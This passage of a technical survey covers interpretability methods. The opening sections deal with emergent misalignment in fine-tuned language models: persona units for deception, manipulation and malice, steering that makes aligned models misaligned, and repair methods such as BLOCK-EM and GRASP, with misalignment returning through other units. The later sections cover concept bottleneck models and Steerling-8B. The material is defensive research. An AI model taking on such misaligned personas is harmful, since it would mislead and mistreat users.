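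Turning up one unit in a healthy model raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted validation by 40%, in both cases more than any other unit tested. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory writing. Anyone searching the units' descriptions for "flattery" or "malice" would probably have passed over one about politics.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the units at the other end of the ranking, which had become less active. The unit whose activity fell most is usually most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and seems to represent the model's normal helpful manner. Turning it back up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other unit that improved behaviour made the answers less coherent. Many of the units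 in this group that improved behaviour most could do little to make an aligned model misaligned, so a search for units that cause misalignment would have missed them.

#### Does it hold for other models?

Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar units. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Units for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and units for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with single units caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers as many as 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these units and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

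*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a group of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so the directions cannot merely describe what the fine-tuning did. The paper also compares them with a random group of directions of the same dimension.

### Repairing the training

Further training can make a lasting repair, and the simplest version works well for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. Some other kinds of bad behaviour took longer to fade, and a few had not quite returned to normal after 180 training steps. Wang and colleagues did not use the SAE for this repair,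 though it had helped them explain the fault.

Sometimes a developer needs to train a model on flawed data without the model learning the flaw. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers choose the directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the activations during fine-tuning. The model then can't lower its loss by strengthening that concept, so it has to learn the task another way. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues object in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) that this removes the concept even where the model has a legitimate use for it. For example, a model that reviews code for security flaws may need some idea of what an attacker would do.

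Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a gentler restriction. They choose SAE units that can both cause misalignment in a healthy model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty for each unit that promotes misalignment:

λ × max(0, value now − value in the original model)²

If a unit had a value of 2 on some word before training and now has 3, the penalty is λ. If it now has 1.5, there is no penalty. The model can therefore keep using the concept as much as it did before. Units that protect against misalignment are instead penalized when they fall below their earlier value.

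Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test was demanding because the model was supposed to learn bad advice on one subject and stay well behaved on everything else. On Llama 3.1 8B, units chosen using bad financial advice also worked for five other subjects. Averaged over all six, misalignment fell by 93%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the model learned its intended task about 4% less well. With much longer training, though, the misalignment came back. They found evidence that the model had begun to produce it through other units or layers, a possibility that CRISP also doesn't rule out.

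Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and then, without using an SAE, finds the strongest single pattern in the resulting weight changes. They argue that this pattern will be the unwanted one, because a persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, whereas a varied task pushes them in many ways. They then discard the trained weights and train the original model again, subtracting that pattern from every update. This leaves in place whatever the original model already did with the pattern.

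In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the model's gain on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the political drift of a model trained on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users. The method depends on the unwanted pattern being the strongest one. If the task itself has a simple, uniform effect on the weights, GRASP could block that effect instead, so its inventors recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it.

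### A debugging sequence

The blackbird example shows how these methods can work together (the numbers are invented). A classifier keeps mistaking Brewer's blackbirds for red-winged ones. An engineer collects 800 new photographs, split evenly between the two species, and sets 400 aside. The classifier makes 60 mistakes on the other 400.

To find a possible cause of the errors, she compares the units' attribution on wrong and right answers. Unit 212 ranks highest, and the photographs that activate it most all show reeds. She then marks by hand which photographs contain reeds. The classifier gets 40 of 100 Brewer's blackbirds wrong in photographs with reeds and 5 of 100 in photographs without them. Because she labelled the reeds by hand, this result establishes the fault whether or not unit 212 detects reeds well.

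Next she tests the unit's effect on the 400 photographs she put aside, where the classifier also makes 60 mistakes. She needs fresh photographs because unit 212 ranked first out of thousands, and a top-ranked unit usually looks better on the data used to rank it than on new data. For comparison, she switches off, one at a time, 20 random units that are about as active as unit 212. The hazard concepts in the triage study failed this kind of check.

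| Change | Mistakes corrected (of 60) | Right answers broken (of 340) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 212 set to zero | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| A random unit set to zero (average) | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Retraining on more varied photographs | 48 | 4 | 44 |

Unit 212 clearly matters, so she looks at the photographs the classifier now gets wrong. All eight show red-winged blackbirds among reeds with the shoulder patch hidden. The classifier had been getting them right for a bad reason, so she may decide to accept these errors. She also tests the classifier on every other species it was trained to recognize, because identifying another marsh bird could depend on the same unit.

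Setting the unit to zero doesn't train the classifier to use the red patch, so she collects photographs of Brewer's blackbirds among reeds and red-winged blackbirds in open fields, and retrains the model on them. If she couldn't get such photographs, she could follow SHIFT and retrain only the final classifier on the original photographs, with unit 212 set to zero.

Retraining the whole model may change what unit 212 represents, so she can't confirm the repair by checking whether the unit has stopped activating. Her hand-made labels for reeds still apply, so she can use them to compare the error rates with and without reeds again. She can repeat the comparison after any later training, in case the fault returns through a different mechanism.

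## What makes learned concepts easier to edit?

The engineer in the blackbird example labelled the reeds by hand because she couldn't rely on unit 212 to find them all. Most methods that make learned concepts easier to edit also reintroduce labels, ranging from about 80 examples to more than a trillion tokens of text.

| Remedy | What it improves | Concept labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train some units on labels | Meaning and value, for those units | One per concept for every training image |
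| Anchor a concept to a fixed direction | Meaning | Fewer than one training example in a thousand |
| Fine-tune the later layers on corrected activations | Response | A small labelled set |
| Rehearse corrections during training | Response | One per concept for every training image |
| Build a concept layer into a language model | Meaning, and some control over bypasses | Machine-made labels for over a trillion tokens |

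The identifiable SAE needs no labels and is designed to learn the same units in every run, but that consistency doesn't make the units match human concepts.

### Mixing labelled and unlabelled units

A CBM can't use anything outside its list of concepts. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, add unlabeled units to cover what the list omits. On the bird data, 112 units learn from concept labels and 144 learn without them. As in SENN, the weights on all 256 values change from one photograph to the next.

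The mixed model misclassified 17.7% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for a CBM with only the labelled units and 19.1% for a model with only unlabelled ones. Adding 16 unlabelled units to the CBM reduced its error to 18.3%. On the dash-camera images from the previous chapter, the mixed model's average F1 was 0.658, compared with 0.610 for the CBM.

But the extra units don't replace missing labels, even though they supply useful information. Sawada and Nakamura removed labelled concepts at random and added an unlabelled unit for each one, keeping the total at 112. The model classified birds almost as well as before, but its match with human concepts fell about as fast as it did in a CBM that lost the labels and got no extra units.

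Sawada and Nakamura didn't test interventions, and the unlabelled units could interfere with them. Saliency maps for one such unit covered traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. If a person corrects "traffic light is red" from 0 to 1, this unit keeps its old value and may still count towards "go forward". The model also computes the weights from the image, so the correction doesn't change them either.

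Labels could also prevent absorption in an SAE. A supervised SAE reserves some units for labelled concepts and adds a concept loss for them, as in a CBM. In the earlier example, "sofa" had activations of (1, 0) and "short" had (1, 1), and the sparsity penalty favoured an S unit that was inactive on "short". If the labels require the S unit to equal 1 on both words, its direction must be (1, 0) to reconstruct "sofa", and the "short" unit has to supply the remaining (0, 1).

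In this example, the labels must specify the unit's value, not just whether it is active. If the S unit could equal 2 on "short", the other unit's direction could be (−1, 1), since 2 × (1, 0) + (−1, 1) is also (1, 1). First letters are easy to label this way, but few people would agree on a numerical value for "formal tone".

### Fixing a concept's direction in advance

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* needs far fewer labels because it reserves a direction for a concept before training starts. Its test model is a small autoencoder that takes the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, converts them into four activations and reconstructs the colour. The model rescales the activations to a length of 1, so every colour lies on the surface of a sphere. Two penalties then arrange the colours:

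- **Separation:** the average of (**z** · **z**′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours, where **z** and **z**′ are their activations. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 to this average, and a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing, so the penalty only pushes apart colours that nearly coincide.
- **Anchoring:** 1 − **z** · **v** for examples labelled "red", where **v** is the reserved direction (1, 0, 0, 0). This is zero when the example lies exactly along **v**.

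About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label "red", and about 108 others had the label "vibrant". The "vibrant" labels kept vivid colours in the first two dimensions, where they formed a colour wheel.

To suppress red, the researchers subtracted the part of the activations along **v**. They also tried deleting the first dimension permanently by setting its weights to zero. The table shows how much each change increased the reconstruction error.

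| Colour | Red suppressed | First dimension deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 |
| Lime, purple, grey | 0.000 | 0.000 |

We would expect an error of 0.25 if the model turned pure red into middle grey, because all three amounts would be wrong by 0.5. Suppression therefore removed red almost completely. It slightly affected yellow and magenta, red's neighbours on the colour wheel, and left unrelated colours unchanged.

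Deleting the dimension also destroyed cyan, which is opposite red on the wheel, at about (−1, 0, 0, 0), and so depends on the same dimension. A direction with a known meaning can still represent a second concept at its other end. Subtracting everything along **v** should have removed cyan too, so the researchers presumably suppressed only colours on red's side of the wheel. They later added further constraints to make deletion more selective.

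The figures come from one of 60 runs, the most selective of the good ones, but the method didn't depend on a lucky seed. In that run, a colour's squared similarity to red explained 99% of the variation in its error after suppression, compared with an average of 95% over all runs. With only unlabelled data, the axes would have been free to rotate, as in the example of size and brightness, but about 80 labels were enough to fix one axis.

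Colours are an unusually easy case, since three numbers describe them completely and everyone knows how they relate to one another. The method also requires someone to choose the concept before training, so it can't be used for faults that nobody has anticipated.

### Measuring and training the response

Even a unit with a clear meaning is no use for corrections if the later layers ignore it. Laguna and colleagues turned response into a quantity that training can increase. In the notation used earlier for CBMs, where g predicts the concepts and f predicts the answer from them, their measure is

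intervenability = E[L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y)]

Here c′ is the list of concept values after a correction, y is the right answer and L is the loss. The average, E, covers both the inputs and the corrections that people might make. Suppose a person corrects three photographs, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class:

| Photograph | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in loss |
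|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.25 |

The intervenability is about 0.5, even though the third correction did harm. This average depends on which corrections it includes. It measures how much an expert could help if the corrections use true concept values, but only how much damage someone could do if they are random switches, like those De Santis and colleagues used to test LCBM.

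An ordinary network has no list of concepts to correct, so Laguna and colleagues search for activations from which a probe predicts the desired concept values. They then fine-tune the later layers to give the right answer from those activations. The earlier layers and the probe stay the same, so fine-tuning changes how the network responds to concepts without changing how it represents them.

The method made the most difference on chest X-rays, where the network predicts whether a scan shows any abnormality and the concepts are 13 findings taken from radiologists' reports. Correcting these findings did not help the original network. After fine-tuning, corrections helped, and the network performed better with them than a CBM did. Its score without corrections also rose slightly, from 0.789 to 0.808 on the detection measure used in AxBench, compared with 0.765 for the CBM.

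Fine-tuning needs concept labels only for a small validation set. On artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues used just 0.5% of that set. The method also worked on CIFAR-10 with labels from CLIP, but CLIP also supplied the corrections, so this test doesn't show whether a person's corrections would have helped.

### Rehearsing corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues, in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), argue that CBMs often respond badly to corrections because they never encounter any during training. Their model, IntCEM, rehearses them. It is a concept embedding model with two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and it mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

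p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

A correction sets p to 1 or 0. In each training step, a program corrects about a quarter of the concepts at random. A small network then chooses up to six more to correct, one at a time. If T is the number of these extra corrections, the loss on the answer is

(loss before them + 1.1ᵀ × loss after them) / (1 + 1.1ᵀ)

A wrong answer after five extra corrections therefore counts 1.6 times as much as one before them. The small network learns by imitating an oracle that has access to the right answer and always picks the concept whose correction would help most. When people use the model, this network can suggest which concept to check next.

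Without corrections, IntCEM was about as accurate as earlier models, classifying 78.0% of the birds correctly compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. With corrections in random order, it was more accurate than they were on all five tasks. On birds and on photographs of celebrities, it eventually did better with random corrections than the ordinary model did with corrections chosen by the oracle.

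IntCEM's rehearsed changes always move concepts towards their true values, so the classifier lowers its loss by following them. The random switching in LCBM's training has nearly the opposite effect, since it teaches the classifier to ignore changes. IntCEM's approach needs concept labels for every training image, because an unlabelled unit has no true value to rehearse with.

IntCEM's better response to corrections also came with some loss of meaning in its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues detected more leakage in IntCEM than in CBMs or ordinary concept embedding models. They suggest that leakage may be healthy here, because a correction switches to another vector computed from the same image, which can preserve the extra information. That helps accuracy, but someone who switches on "red wing" may also be adding information about the rest of the bird. IntCEM also responds more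 to wrong corrections, including malicious ones.

### A language model with a built-in concept layer

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has a concept layer just before its output. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the design, and the figures here are the developer's own. For each token, the layer splits the model's final activations into three parts:

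activations = supervised concepts + discovered concepts + residual

For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 of its 33,732 supervised concepts and 128 of its 101,196 discovered concepts. Every concept has its own direction, and the residual is whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs drew the supervised concepts from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, although Basu and colleagues call them medical.

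This is much like an SAE with its reconstruction error added back, except that the language model trains together with the concept layer and a quarter of the concepts have labels.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each concept's contribution to the score of each possible next token can be calculated exactly. Suppose the score for "Paris" is 5, with 3 from supervised concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the residual. If the concept "France" contributes 2, removing it lowers the score to exactly 3. An SAE in the middle of a model doesn't allow such a precise prediction.

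#### Where the labels came from

No list of concepts existed on this scale, so Guide Labs built software that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the supervised concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages. In a small study, people looked at the words most typical of each concept and rated possible names for it out of 5. The software's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But when a group of annotators saw only the words, they found a recognisable concept 55% of the time.

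Each label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. Training therefore combines the concept's values k₁, k₂, … at the individual tokens into the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93, so one clear occurrence is enough.

The model also needed the labels for much of its training. Guide Labs first fed the true concepts to the output layer, then gradually mixed in the model's own predictions. In tests with a smaller model, they either kept using the true concepts half the time or phased them out. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words each concept promoted matched its name. The rating reached about 3.7 in the version that kept the true concepts and levelled off near 2.6 in the version that phased them out, although both predicted text equally well.

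The concept layer seems to reduce the model's ability only slightly. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs says the other six used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

#### Does the layer prevent bypasses?

This layer's three parts add up to exactly the original activations, so it doesn't filter anything out, unlike the bottleneck in a basic CBM. Guide Labs kept the residual because removing it from a smaller model sharply reduced that model's performance.

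Concepts reportedly account for 87.6% of the model's next-token scores, but this includes discovered concepts, which nobody defined in advance. If someone removes the concept "France", a discovered concept might still favour "Paris". Training penalises correlation between the supervised and discovered parts, but uncorrelated parts can still carry some of the same information. The overlap that the penalty measures also rose sharply late in pretraining, and further training reduced it by only 19%.

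An exact calculation doesn't prevent side effects. Subtracting a concept's direction lowers the scores of words that point the same way, but raises those of words that point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract only from the scores of words that the concept promotes.

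#### Learning to respond to steering

After pretraining, even the model's own concept directions didn't steer it reliably. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly Guide Labs added the concepts' directions to the earlier layers. Guide Labs thinks this happened because the model had never encountered an added direction during training.

The next stage of training therefore included four short phases of steering. These phases added a concept's direction at tokens labelled with that concept and rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and favouring words typical of the concept. The table shows average grades, out of 2, for 72 concepts. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two averages.

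| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After pretraining, prompted | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Some of this improvement came from the rest of the training. In a direct comparison on a shorter run, the steering phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mainly by improving the quality of the text, and hardly changed the model's results on ability tests. The combined scores are also on the high side, because they average the grades before combining them, as Arad and colleagues did. Combining the grades for each text before averaging gives the final model 0.96 instead of 1.15.

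Steering improved after the model was trained with it, but only to about the level prompting had reached before that extra training. The benefit may not extend to the triage test, where Basu and colleagues set concept values instead of adding directions to earlier layers.

### Have the discovered concepts passed the same tests?

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines the concepts the model learned without labels. The researchers name each concept by looking at the words its direction promotes most. They found concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken characters. Like the method in *Discover-then-Name*, this naming method describes the direction an intervention would use.

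The discovered concepts scored lower than the supervised ones on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, mostly 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45. A language model that saw each concept's top words and label rated both groups about equally. It gave most concepts 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness, and Guide Labs conclude that the discovered concepts are "not filler".

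That seems fair, but these ratings don't measure what happens when someone changes a concept. A direction can promote a neat list of words and still have unpredictable effects on a whole paragraph. Guide Labs says users can also steer with discovered concepts, but the steering scores come from concepts with a written name and description, because the comparison with prompting requires them. The discovered concepts were also left out of the steering practice, because it relied on labelled tokens and words typical of each label.

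Three quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts are therefore in much the same position as ordinary SAE units. They may work well, but the published comparison of their names and coherence can't show that they do. A fair test would name a random sample of them, steer with each one, and grade the results alongside those for supervised concepts.

### When the right concept is missing

A model with labelled concepts can still be hard to correct if the labels leave out a concept that matters. The robot pictures of Skirzyński and colleagues are a good test of this because the researchers wrote the rule that determines each robot's type. They therefore know that the annotators' list, which has six kinds of foot, leaves out the concept that matters, which is whether the feet are pointy or flat.

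They judge a model by its accuracy after corrections, minus the accuracy of an ordinary network without a concept layer. Intervenability, the accuracy gained from corrections, can mislead on its own. With unlimited perfect corrections, the CBM with the annotators' list gained 8.1 percentage points but ended about two points below the ordinary network, which scored 88%. The CBM with the complete list gained less, 7.5 points, but ended four points above the ordinary network.

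The researchers also tested three designs that let image information reach the classifier without passing through the listed concepts, which might make up for the missing concept. These are CEM, the concept embedding model that IntCEM extends; ProbCBM, which represents each concept with a probability distribution; and ECBM, which learns concepts and answers jointly. The table shows accuracy without corrections and with unlimited corrections from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time, and a language model given the image.

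| Concept list | Model | None | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Complete | CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Complete | ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Complete | ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 84.7% |
| Annotators' | CBM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Annotators' | CEM | 85.8% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
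| Annotators' | ProbCBM | 86.1% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Annotators' | ECBM | 74.0% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 75.7% |

With the annotators' list, none of the four models beat the ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. After all the corrections, the CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar ones. All six foot concepts are false for an unfamiliar foot, so their true values don't describe its shape.

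The other three designs failed for different reasons:

- **CEM** encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a form that its classifier couldn't use. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet read the shape with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet were right between 30% and 90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones.
- **ProbCBM** replaces a corrected concept's image-based vector with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". If the model can't detect the concept, these two vectors are nearly identical, so a correction removes information from the image and adds almost none.
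- **ECBM** uses one representation of the image for both the concepts and the answer. Learning an incomplete list made that representation worse. When the researchers trained it without the concept losses, it was eight points more accurate.

Extra capacity therefore didn't let people correct the missing concept. Sawada and Nakamura's mixed model would probably have the same problem, since its unlabelled units didn't come to represent the concepts that lost their labels.

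#### Who makes the corrections

The expert and the language model were both right about 80% of the time, yet the expert helped the CBM much more. With the complete and annotators' lists, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model achieved 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept the CBM most often needed help with. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped as well.

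More corrections sometimes helped less. With the complete list, the expert raised the CBM's accuracy to 88.6% when limited to correcting one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% with no limit. The extra corrections probably went to concepts that the CBM already predicted well, where a person who is wrong a fifth of the time introduces more errors than they fix.

The knees concept also shows how a lasting edit can interfere with later corrections. The CBM's predictions of whether a robot had knees were no better than guesses, so an engineer might reasonably set that concept's weight to zero. Doing so made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting the concept then had no effect, and the total gain from corrections fell from about eight points to one or two.

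#### Cheaper labels

Using machines instead of people reduces the cost of labels, but in this benchmark it meant that corrections lowered accuracy. This happened to the CBM labelled by CLIP, a CBM whose concepts a language model had chosen, and a CBM that used single words ranked by CLIP. CEM's accuracy hardly changed, because few robots needed a correction.

To confirm that leakage was the cause, the researchers replaced each predicted probability with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so 0.8 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. This corrected no mistakes, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. Anyone with a trained CBM can run this check without an expert or new labels.

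#### A task with a complete list

In the second part of the benchmark, the list of concepts is complete by definition. A model classifies images of filled-in Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model must be right on 99% of the boards it classifies, and it can pass uncertain ones to a person.

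A CBM decided 79.8% of the boards by itself, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. The comparison isn't quite even, since the CBM learned from 27 concept labels for each board as well as the answer. The share rose to 84.0% when people checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, and to 88.5% when they could check every concept. Because checking takes time, the net saving subtracts the share of concepts that people had to check. It was 81.9% with the limit of three and 74.5% without it, although results varied widely between runs.

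Even here, the concepts have to be easy to detect. If a model gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 24% of boards will have at least one wrong concept. At 3%, 56% will. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the pictures blurry, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards the CBM could decide alone fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.
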